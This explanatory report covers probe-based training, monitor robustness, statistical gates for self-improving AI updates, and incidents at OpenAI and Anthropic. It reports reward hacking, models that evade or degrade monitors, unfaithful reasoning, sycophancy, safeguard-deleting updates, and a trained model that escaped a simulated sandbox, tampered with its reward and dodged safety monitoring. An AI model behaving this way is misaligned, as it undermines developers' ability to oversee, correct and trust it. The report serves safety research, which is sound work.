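Training Qwen against a single linear probe raised its share of honest answers from 47% to 63%, and training it against a group of linear probes raised the share to 75%. These figures come from 100 prompts, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmark, so the true gains may be somewhat smaller.

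They also compared probe training with DPO on Mistral, giving both methods the same pairs of harmful and harmless answers. With few pairs, probe training left the model less harmful than DPO did, at similar general ability, but with 5,000 pairs the methods were about equal. On Llama, DPO did best when an attacker added an optimised string to the request, while probe training did much better when the attacker supplied the start of the answer.

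Lower harmfulness didn't always mean better behaviour. At the selected checkpoints, models trained with continuously updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others, especially Mistral, gave empty or garbled text. The probe loss penalises harmful activations but doesn't specify a good response, so training can replace one fault with another. The honesty experiments went better, producing coherent answers that challenged false premises. A developer should therefore read the answers as well as check the harmfulness score.

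The KL penalty isn't a general safeguard for monitoring either. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two reinforcement-learning runs in which models learned to reward hack. The model trained with a KL penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match its output, while the other model's reasoning was faithful. Two runs can't establish that the penalty caused the difference, but they are a reason to test whether a model's reasoning is faithful rather than rely on the penalty.

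### Whether monitoring survived

The new probes' high AUROC supports Libon and colleagues' main claim, that training on probes need not prevent later monitoring. But they fitted and tested the new probes on stored, labelled texts, so the high AUROC shows that the updated model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text. It is less direct evidence that a probe would catch the model's own future misbehaviour. On texts from the honesty benchmark, monitoring was weak even before training, with new probes reaching an AUROC of only 0.73 then and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

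"Still monitorable" can also mean several things. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the developer uses after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new non-linear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output |

Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes and reported results from the best layer, so their main test allowed both the probe and the layer to change. A developer who plans to keep using the original probe needs level 1. The frozen-probe runs tested that level, and the probe clearly failed as an alarm.

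Fel and colleagues let gradients flow through the probe score in some of their reinforcement-learning experiments on reward hacking. The original probe became much less accurate, even where the hacking stopped, but a new linear probe recovered the signal. In the runs without that gradient, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

They also repeated the harmlessness experiment, this time computing the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the responses. Compared with the continuously updated probes they tested, this produced less harmful models at the same level of general ability and preserved monitoring better. Libon and colleagues' frozen probe read a model whose activations were changing, but here both the probe and the model it reads stay fixed, so training can lower the score only by changing the text. The developer has to run a second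 model and still has to check that it scores new kinds of text correctly.

### Choosing answers with a probe, or training through it

In a smaller experiment, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) also compared these two approaches. It used Gemma 3 1B, an open model without alignment training, to write replies to toxic online comments. In the first approach, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the probe's scores determined which became the preferred and rejected examples for DPO. No gradient passed through the probe. For comparison, an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs in another run.

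| What chose the pairs | Toxic replies | Held-out probes, AUROC | New probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training with the classifier reduced toxicity slightly more than training with probes, but monitoring worked better after training with probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer low-scoring answers makes the model more likely to keep the features the probe reads, though they did not test this explanation.

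The second approach fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, with a penalty whose gradient passed through the probe to limit the damage. Toxicity rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the run without the penalty, but a new probe reached 0.973.

These results tentatively favour choosing examples over training through the probe. The toxicity test used 100 prompts, so the 3-point benefit of the penalty amounts to three replies, and the researchers ran each version with a single random seed. Toxicity is also visible in the text, so the study can't show what would happen with a property such as deception, where a developer would have more reason to read activations.

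### OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning

A monitor can also influence training by mistake. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes these as potentially far more effective than monitors that see only actions and outputs. To protect chain-of-thought monitors, OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning.

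In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some training runs had broken this rule. Language models that graded responses for reinforcement learning could see the model's reasoning, so what it wrote there could raise or lower its reward. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* puts the share at 1.5% of training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem after building a system that automatically searches training runs for such exposure. Anthropic has made a similar mistake.

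OpenAI ran two main kinds of test for lost monitorability. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

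Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft, mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern about deploying the affected models. The remaining concern is effects too rare for these tests to detect. If a model mentioned harmful goals in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader lowered its reward only in those cases, that would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or 15 samples per million. The model might stop mentioning such goals while its average monitorability score stayed the same.

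The comparison of graders can't rule this out. Two graders that never see the reasoning may disagree in perhaps 3% of cases because their instructions differ, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing it. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, and the various properties it tested did not change. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. This is good evidence about those properties, but rare statements about a model's goals might respond differently.

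Redwood Research put the chance that the grading suppressed such statements at roughly 3%. Even if it did, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's inclinations, and later models trained on its outputs could inherit the problem. Redwood also notes that the case rests partly on trust in OpenAI, which did not share all the evidence behind its claims. OpenAI has published code for calculating its monitorability metric, but left out evaluations that rely on private or restricted data.

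Removing the exposure doesn't by itself restore lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a repair that doesn't use any monitor's judgement: training the model to increase the *mutual information* between its reasoning and its output, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about what the model will do. If a model chooses equally often between two actions, the mutual information is one bit when its reasoning always reveals the choice and zero when it never does. This avoids rewarding the model for satisfying a particular monitor, but a developer would still need to test whether separate monitors can use the new reasoning.

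### Keeping a monitor unseen

Some researchers want to reserve certain monitors for testing only. The simplest version is a *held-out probe*. The developer fits it on separate examples and never lets its scores affect the reward, the gradient or the choice of training data. If deception scores fall on the probe used in training but not on the held-out probe, the developer has a reason to doubt that the model has become less deceptive.

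Keeping a monitor out of training protects it only from the pressure of being a training target. In Wehner and Fritz's run with the text classifier, no probe influenced the training, yet both old and new probes did worse than in the runs that used probes. A held-out probe can still become less accurate as the model changes, but the developer can refit it and keep it independent as long as its results stay out of training.

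A monitor kept out of training needs separate labelled examples. Wehner and Fritz used 500 labelled responses for each probe, which is manageable for toxicity, but reliable labels for deception are much harder to obtain. Keeping a monitor out of training also limits how the developer can correct the model. If the held-out monitor is the only one that detects a fault, the developer can reject the update or look for the cause in the data, but can't train directly on the monitor's score without losing it as an independent check. Fixing the data may not be enough, since searching and filtering it left most of the problem in place in Fel and colleagues' sycophancy experiment.

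The separation can also fail indirectly. If a developer keeps revising an update until the held-out monitor stops raising alarms, the developer is selecting for updates that pass it, even though its score never enters the reward. If a self-updating model can run code, as Fan and colleagues' model could, the developer would also have to store the held-out probe and its examples where that code can't reach them.

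In small models, new probes recovered most of the signal for toxicity and openly harmful requests after training, so permanently reserving a probe for these may add little. The case for reserving one is stronger for deception and rare signs of harmful goals, where a developer has fewer reliable labels for rebuilding a damaged monitor. A developer could train on one monitor and reserve another, but would need an automatic check of what the training program can read. OpenAI had a rule against training on reasoning, but discovered violations of it only after building such a check.

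## Deciding whether the next update may go ahead

A refitted or held-out monitor improves the evidence that reaches the gate, the rule that decides whether an update goes into service. The developer should fix that rule before seeing the results, and it should specify:

- the inputs, meaning which tests, probe readings and audit findings count;
- the comparison, which may be with the previous version, a fixed reference model or both;
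- the error limits, meaning how often the gate may accept a bad update or turn away a good one;
- the outcomes, which are to accept the update, hold it for an audit, reject it or roll back.

A rollback, unlike a rejection, reverses an earlier acceptance because of later evidence. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses a slightly different set of decisions: accept, hold, reject and "no solution found". The last keeps the old version when the evidence is too weak to support a change, and it is useful to record this separately from a failed test.

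Most published gates apply to changes in the prompts or code around a fixed model, and they test whether a change makes the system better at its tasks. The same statistical methods work for weight updates, since they need only the test results of two versions. It is much less clear that they work for testing whether an update makes the model more harmful.

### Finding no harm and ruling it out

An updated model that complies with 2% of harmful requests would still refuse 100 in a row about 13% of the time, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. Testers who saw only those 100 refusals could truthfully report that they found no harm.

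A more informative report states how much harm the test has ruled out. After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 100 | above 3% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% |
| 30,000 | above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The two kinds of report lead to different rules for approving an update. If the rule is to reject an update only when tests find harm, running fewer tests makes approval easier, and an untested update always passes. Requiring tests to rule out harm above a stated rate has the opposite effect: fewer tests make approval harder, and no update can pass untested.

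However, requiring zero failures will sometimes block an update that meets the limit. If an update's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, 30,000 trials will produce at least one failure 26% of the time. The developer could instead allow one failure and run about 47,400 trials, which gives the same assurance and rejects only 8% of such updates.

### What a single alarm means

Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones. Suppose a developer uses a monitor with those error rates on 10,000 updates, of which one in 100 is harmful:

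| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Harmless updates | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in three is real. In the original experiment, almost every alarm was real because nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous. The monitor's error rates are the same, but harmless updates are now so common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the harmful ones.

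A gate that rejected every update with an alarm would therefore discard two harmless updates for each harmful one. Ignoring the alarm would be worse, since an alarm raises the chance that the update is harmful from 1% to 33%. Holding the update for an audit makes sense, and the developer would have to audit only 3% of updates.

An update that passes an audit after raising an alarm is still more likely to be harmful than the average update. Suppose the audit misses 20% of harmful updates and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. Of the 296 updates with alarms, it would clear about 20 harmful and 188 harmless ones. A cleared update would therefore have a 9% chance of being harmful, nine times the average. The developer might reasonably want a second, different audit before accepting it.

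The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the monitor still works. If the monitor misses 1.8% of harmful updates, an update that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 5,400 chance of being harmful. Nghiem and colleagues found a 68% miss rate when they left all the advice data out of calibration. At that miss rate, and with the same false-alarm rate, an update that raises no alarm has a 0.7% chance of being harmful, only slightly below the 1% the developer began with.

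### Comparing versions question by question

Many self-improving systems keep any change that raises an average score. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines this rule in agents that edit a *skill document*, which holds written instructions for a model whose weights stay fixed. An edit can raise the average while breaking tasks the agent could already do. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a set of office tasks, accepted edits broke 42.8% of the tasks the agent had previously solved.

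A paired test helps a developer judge whether an update's higher score could be due to chance. It compares wins, the questions that only the new version answers correctly, with losses, the questions that only the old version answers correctly, and ignores the rest. Suppose one update has 8 wins and no losses, and another has 20 wins and 12 losses. Both raise the total by eight correct answers. If the updates had no real effect, wins and losses would be equally likely, and a result at least this good would occur 0.4% of the time for the first update and 11% of the time for the second.

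SAGE can also count a loss more heavily than a win, and it limits the share of solved tasks that an edit may break. If the evidence isn't strong enough, it keeps the old document. In tests with five benchmarks and four models, SAGE broke fewer solved tasks than the usual rule in 19 of 20 combinations and tied in the other. Its final score was the highest in all 20, so being more selective did not lower performance.

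*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much an update must gain on the tasks the current version fails to outweigh possible losses on the others. Suppose the current version fails 20% of tasks, and an update changes its scores on the rest by at most 2 points on average. In the worst case, all those changes are losses, which would lower the overall score by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. Gains on the failed tasks must therefore add more than 1.6 points to the overall score, plus a margin for measurement error. After accepting an update, the developer has to collect new reference scores, because the new version succeeds and fails on different tasks.

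### Stopping a test early

Running thousands of trials on every update is expensive, so a developer would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because its 5% error rate holds only if the developer checks the result once, at a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who checks after every trial has many chances to stop on a result that is significant only by chance.

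An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error limit however often the developer looks. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, builds one from a series of bets. The gate starts with a capital of 1 and stakes half of it on the new version each time the two versions disagree:

- after a win, new capital = 1.5 × old capital
- after a loss, new capital = 0.5 × old capital

The gate accepts the update if the capital reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. With one loss, the update needs ten wins, because nine would bring the capital to 0.5 × 1.5⁹ ≈ 19.2. If the questions run out before the capital reaches 20, the old version stays in use.

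If the new version is no better, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the average capital is at most 1 at any time. A gambler making such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. The gate therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting a given update that is no better, whenever testing stops. In general, requiring a capital of 1/α for acceptance limits the chance of this error to α.

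ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, keeping the weights fixed and editing only the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). In the first experiment, the original prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it greatly improved the model's performance on school mathematics. A gate that accepted any edit with a higher score on 40 practice problems let through 3.0 to 3.4 edits per run on the two larger models, and 30% to 42% of those edits brought no improvement on 120 separate problems. PACE accepted only the one real improvement.

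In a second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the model's answers varied at random. The simple gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

A paired test with a fixed number of questions did almost as well as PACE in both experiments, so much of the benefit seems to come from paired statistical testing rather than from early stopping. PACE also loses some real gains, capturing 14 of the 18 points available when ZayxShawn made the planted instruction milder. Its 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so it offers little protection over a long run.

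### An error budget for the whole run

If a developer tests 100 worthless updates independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%. On average, five will pass.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for a neural network, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes accepting strong test evidence instead and keeping the total risk of error over the whole run within a budget.

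One way to divide a 5% budget is to allow test number k an error of

αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances for the first n tests add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which never reaches 5%. The table shows how the allowance shrinks, and how many straight wins an update would need if the gate used PACE's bets:

| Test | Error allowed | Capital required | Straight wins needed |
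|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

Although the hundredth update's error allowance is 5,000 times smaller than the first's, it needs only about three times as many consecutive wins to pass. But an update that is only slightly better rarely wins every comparison. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a test of up to 512 observations detects a modest improvement 29% of the time with a 5% error allowance, but less than 5% of the time with the tenth update's allowance. No test with that many observations could detect the improvement more than 15% of the time at the tenth update's allowance.

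For each update, the procedure is as follows:

1. The system proposes candidates and may screen them on development data.
2. It chooses one and freezes it, together with the current version, the score and the test.
3. The gate reserves the next error allowance before it sees any results.
4. It collects fresh paired results and accepts the candidate only if they meet the requirement.
5. It records the outcome. The allowance counts as spent even if the candidate fails or the test breaks off.

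The chance that the run ever accepts an update that fails to improve the score is at most 5% if three conditions hold. Each test must be valid even when earlier results influenced the choice of candidate. The system must deploy the exact version it tested, and nothing it changes may alter the gate, the gate's data or the record of error allowances already used. To conclude that the model only gets better, the developer must also keep the score and the distribution of test cases the same throughout.

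Wu and colleagues first tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on a program that calculates areas under curves, with updates that changed how many intervals the program used. In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, a gate that relied on a quick screening accepted at least one non-improving update in 76.5% of runs, while the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none. The Statistical Gödel Machine needed about nine times as many paired evaluations as the screening gate, and its final success rate was only slightly higher, at 77.7% compared with 75.8%. A gate with a separate 5% error limit for each test also accepted no non-improving updates, and it needed fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

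In a simulation with artificial effects, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates with no effect, and the more cautious gate also rejected enough good updates to end with a lower score. The budget probably isn't worthwhile when an error means accepting a useless change to a prompt, but a developer may judge differently when a single wrong acceptance could give a model dangerous habits.

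Only one of the experiments changed a neural network's weights. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, then trained three further versions of it with different learning rates and tested the best one on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The new version was right where the old one was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted it. They then trained three more versions from this one. The best of them had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but on the 25,000 test draws it was right where its parent was wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the gate rejected it and kept the parent. The gate worked as intended both times, but two decisions are too few to show how often it would make a mistake, and the researchers measured only accuracy.

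### Limiting the share of bad updates

With a budget for any error at all, a long run may stop accepting updates. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate called TRUST that instead limits the share of accepted updates that are bad. They call its expected value the *false evolution rate*:

false evolution rate = average over runs of (bad updates accepted / all updates accepted)

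An update is bad if it lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance compared with the previous version. A run that accepts ten updates, two of them bad, contributes 0.2 to the average share of accepted updates that are bad. A run that accepts none contributes zero.

TRUST uses bets like PACE's, but the capital required changes during the run. Suppose the limit on the false evolution rate is 30% over 30 rounds, and the gate divides it equally, allotting 1 percentage point to each round. The error allowance for a test is then 1% times one more than the number of updates accepted so far. The first update needs a capital of 100. After four acceptances, the allowance is 5% and the required capital falls to 20. The requirement can fall because one mistake is a smaller share of five accepted updates than of one. A language model adjusts the allotments according to how promising each candidate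 looks, but the guarantee holds even if its judgement is poor.

The guarantee depends on the developer choosing a large enough correction for reused test questions. Updates designed with feedback from earlier tests may do better on those questions than on new ones, and the correction has to cover this advantage. Gao and colleagues offer no way to calculate the correction from data. In one of their experiments, the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement was 23% without the correction and zero with a strong one.

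They tested TRUST on changes to the prompts, memory, routing and workflow around two fixed models, with questions that required reading or programming. Averaged over six combinations of task and model, with five runs of each:

| Gate | Gain in score (points) | Accepted updates that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

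TRUST's advantage in score is small, and PACE made slightly fewer mistakes. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine together accepted three updates across all runs. Both used cruder statistical tests than the betting method, on sets of only 200 examples. With 200 examples and an error allowance of 2.5%, one of those tests would require a measured gain of more than 19 points to accept an update.

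TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues set the tolerance at 10 points and the limit at 30%, so the theorem allows almost a third of accepted updates, on average, to lose 10 points or more. It does not limit how many accepted updates lose 9 points.

Small losses can add up if the gate always compares an update with the previous version. With a tolerance just above 0.5 points, the gate could pass forty updates that each lose 0.5 points, lowering the score by 20 points. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Jean Feng and colleagues on software for medical devices, where this gradual deterioration is known as *bio-creep*. Comparing every update with a fixed reference, with a tolerance of 2 points, would limit the total loss to 2 points.

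A fixed reference can miss a large drop from a single update. If a model has improved from the reference score of 70% to 85%, one update could take it back to 69% and still be within 2 points of the reference. A developer can require an update to pass both comparisons. The developer may not want gains elsewhere to offset losses in refusals or honesty, so each of these properties would need its own tolerance.

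### Repeated attempts at the same update

When a gate rejects an update, a revised version often follows soon afterwards. If the gate passes 5% of bad updates, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 independent bad updates is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The developer then sees an accepted update with a clean test result, and the report may omit the earlier rejections.

More attempts also help find good updates, and Cai and colleagues use the same formula for the chance that a group of candidates contains a good one. The share of passing candidates that are bad depends on how common good candidates are. Suppose 10% of candidates are good, and the gate passes half of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Then 47% of those that pass are bad. If only 1% of candidates are good, that share rises to 91%. When good candidates are rare, a system that keeps trying until something passes will therefore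 mostly accept bad updates.

The attempts may also depend on each other. A model that learns why its last candidate update failed the gate can write one that does better on the test without working better in use. Hidden questions, like those in Zhang and Li's SelfWrite, make this harder, but choosing the best of several candidates still favours updates that happen to do well on those questions.

The Statistical Gödel Machine addresses part of this by counting every test against the budget, including failed ones. Restarting the system must not reset the count. Two candidates from the same round each need their own allowance, unless the test accounts for both. A developer could also limit the number of attempts and have a person review the next one, since a long series of rejections is a reason to look at what the system is trying to do.

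### What a gate on alignment needs

The gates described so far limit the following errors:

| Gate | What the system changed | What the researchers measured | Error that the gate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | System prompts | Correct answers in mathematics and science | Accepting a given update that isn't better |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | A numerical program's settings, and an image classifier's weights | Tasks solved, and classification accuracy | Accepting any non-improving update during the run |
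| TRUST | Prompts, memory, routing and workflow | Scores in reading and programming | Too large a share of accepted updates that lose too much |

None of them limits harmful behaviour. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover catastrophic rare losses.

For a gate on alignment, the developer would have to assume that each update is harmful and require evidence against it. Showing with 95% confidence that one update's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the 5% chance of error is shared across all updates in the run, the number rises to about 37,000 for the first update, 77,000 for the tenth and 122,000 for the hundredth. A model that updates every hour would need nearly 3 million trials a day by its hundredth update. The developer would have to accept a higher failure rate, combine many small updates into one, or test fewer updates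 more thoroughly.

A developer could instead concentrate on difficult scenarios, where failures are more frequent and take fewer trials to find. To convert the failure rate in those scenarios into a rate in ordinary use, the developer would need to know how often such scenarios occur. The trials also have to be independent. Running 100 scenarios 300 times each gives 30,000 conversations but reveals little about other scenarios.

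Recognisable tests weaken the evidence further. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 3,000 of the 30,000 trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they rule out only rates of misbehaviour above 1 in 1,000. Audit methods that measure how often a model suspects a test could roughly estimate the share it recognises. No error budget corrects for this recognition, because the statistics are valid only if the test cases resemble the cases in use.

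An update can also change which situations the model encounters. A coding assistant that gets better at finding software flaws will attract more requests about them, and an agent that takes bolder actions will get into situations its predecessor never reached. If 2% of the situations a new version encounters are of a kind the tests didn't include, the tests can't rule out a failure rate of 2%, however many trials the developer runs. Test results alone can guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 only if the tests cover all but 1 in 10,000 of those situations.

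Cai and colleagues deduct the change in the distribution of tasks from the gain their gate can guarantee. Sengupta makes a similar deduction:

corrected gain = lowest plausible gain − ε × difference between the two versions' score distributions

Here ε expresses how strongly an update changes the conditions in which people use the model. If the lowest plausible gain is 3 points and the distributions differ by 10, an ε of 0.2 leaves a gain of 1 point, so the update can pass, but an ε of 0.4 leaves −1, so it can't. Nobody knows the right value for an ordinary language model. Sengupta keeps the base model's weights fixed, partly to make such changes measurable, and says that the safety of the complete system remains unproven. He left this gate out of the live programming experiments because it took too long, so the improved scores in those experiments are not evidence that the gate works.

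*SAHOO* (2026) comes closer to making updates conditional on alignment. It sets thresholds for alignment drift during repeated self-improvement, and it detected losses of quality after 4.5 cycles on average. But it makes only an implicit comparison with self-improvement without safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much the thresholds contributed.

### Safeguards that a gate can't see disappearing

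A developer may have several safeguards against the same harm, so that if one fails, another still prevents it. Liu and Long (2026) show in *Masked Erosion* that a gate can let a system remove such safeguards one after another. Their agents kept notes with login details for several people, and four written rules discouraged using someone else's. With the main model, two of the rules were each enough on their own to prevent misuse. Deleting one of them therefore caused almost no measurable harm, and the gate's decision depended only on whether the agent completed more tasks.

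In one run by So and colleagues, a gate that checked every risky task in its sample and rejected any new harm still accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused login details in 2.5% of risky tasks with the original model, and in 57.5% when the same instructions were run with a weaker model.

Testing an update on more tasks doesn't necessarily make the decision safer. Some safeguards slow an agent down, so removing them produces a real improvement in its task score, and a larger test is more likely to detect it. In one experiment with a statistical gate, all six agents kept their protection when each test had 20 tasks. With 40 tasks per test, the gate detected the improvement from deleting a safeguard that lowered the score, and all six lost their protection.

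Most of these runs tested deletions that the researchers had planned. When a language model rewrote the rules freely, it rarely deleted a rule but often weakened the checks inside it. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) adds that treating an update as a single unit can obscure which of its lasting changes matter for later safety. If a gate records only "accepted", an auditor has little information to investigate with when two earlier changes turn out to be dangerous together.

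There are two remedies, according to So and colleagues. The gate can restore the original text of the safety rules after every edit, or it can switch off one safeguard at a time and accept an update only if the others still prevent the harm. Restoring the text is easy because the rules are separate from the rest of the agent. The same approach doesn't work for a model's weights, because its refusals and skills share them and a developer can't lock the refusals while the skills change. Switching off safeguards still works for those outside the model. The developer could test an updated model once without its safety instructions and once without the filter that screens its answers, and hold the update if either test shows that the model depends more on these safeguards than it did before.

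## What developers have done when training went wrong

Outside such experiments, OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped or reversed work on some of the most capable models, often because of behaviour they had not tested for. In each case the developer chose the training, mostly reinforcement learning, so none of these models was updating itself. Almost all the details come from the companies themselves, and outside organisations have examined only some of the incidents.

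### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began rolling it back three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote that May that the update had done well in offline evaluations and in A/B tests, where a small share of users try a new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results.

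OpenAI's update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An A/B test was a poor check on the change because it also measured whether users liked the answers. OpenAI restored an earlier version and said that concerns like those its testers had raised could block future releases even when A/B results were good.

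### Three days of training discarded

Anthropic caught two unwanted habits in Claude Mythos Preview while the model was still in training. The model picked them up during reinforcement learning in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

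Anthropic traced the notes to some of its *training environments*, which are tasks packaged with the tools and scoring the model needs to practise them. The prompts in those environments mentioned a reviewer, and the model had carried the habit over to other tasks. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned either habit, discarding three days of training. It changed the environments before resuming because they would probably have taught the same habits again.

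Discarding the training has an advantage over training the habits away, because a checkpoint from before the problem never learned them. Beigi and colleagues' model stopped cheating when they fixed its tests, but soon started again when the faulty tests returned. Choosing an early enough checkpoint is difficult, though. Beigi and colleagues also found early signs in the activations, so the problem may already have begun in a checkpoint that still behaves well. Anthropic describes only the visible habits and does not report checking the activations of the checkpoint it returned to.

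### A month without new environments

By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Its checks had grown from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training, but a person still had to judge each flag. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, the same kind of mistake OpenAI disclosed in May. It traced this to several misconfigurations in software that had become disorderly over time.

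In April, the developer froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The teams used the time to rebuild the software, write a common specification for environments and rewards, and add protections against training on reasoning. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another training run.

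The freeze addressed the backlog, but not every failure came from a lack of time. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the automated checks more precise. Both changes seem necessary, because reviewers who see mostly false alarms have good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

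### What faulty environments can teach a model

To see what its quality control had prevented, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which a model could cheat. In some of them, a model had already cheated during an actual training run, and reviewers had found the others exploitable. Anthropic then tested the trained model in simulations where another language model simulated the output of every tool, so no action affected a real system.

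The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations.

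The comparison with the starting model is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. Training another copy on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would show more precisely how much of the change came from the opportunity to cheat. It is also hard to tell how much harm a smaller share of faulty environments would do. Every environment in the experiment allowed cheating, whereas Anthropic had flagged over 10% of its production environments, and not all of those did. Kaplan's tests, for example, could not detect drift when only a quarter of the training answers were harmful.

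Anthropic thinks its work in the spring is a major reason its released models are unlikely to seek rewards in such dangerous ways, and the experiment makes that plausible. But Anthropic also suspects the faulty environments it missed contributed to the incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises.

### Blocking escapes without rewarding evasion

After those incidents, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It had already built a classifier for its evaluations that detects attempts to probe or escape the *sandbox*, an isolated environment where a model can run code. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

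Using the same classifier in training would create a problem that doesn't arise in an evaluation, because in training the model learns from the outcome. Suppose a model can leave the sandbox to find a task's answer in two ways, one obvious and one disguised, and either would earn a reward of 1 if it weren't blocked. If the classifier blocks only the obvious one, which then earns nothing, training makes only the disguised one more likely. The model would get better at avoiding detection even though nobody deliberately trained it to.

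Anthropic says it modified the training version of the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it, but doesn't explain how. One possibility is to discard every attempt at a task if the classifier flags any of them, so that disguised attempts at that task also earn nothing. This would reduce the incentive but not remove it, because disguised attempts would still earn rewards on tasks where the classifier flagged nothing.

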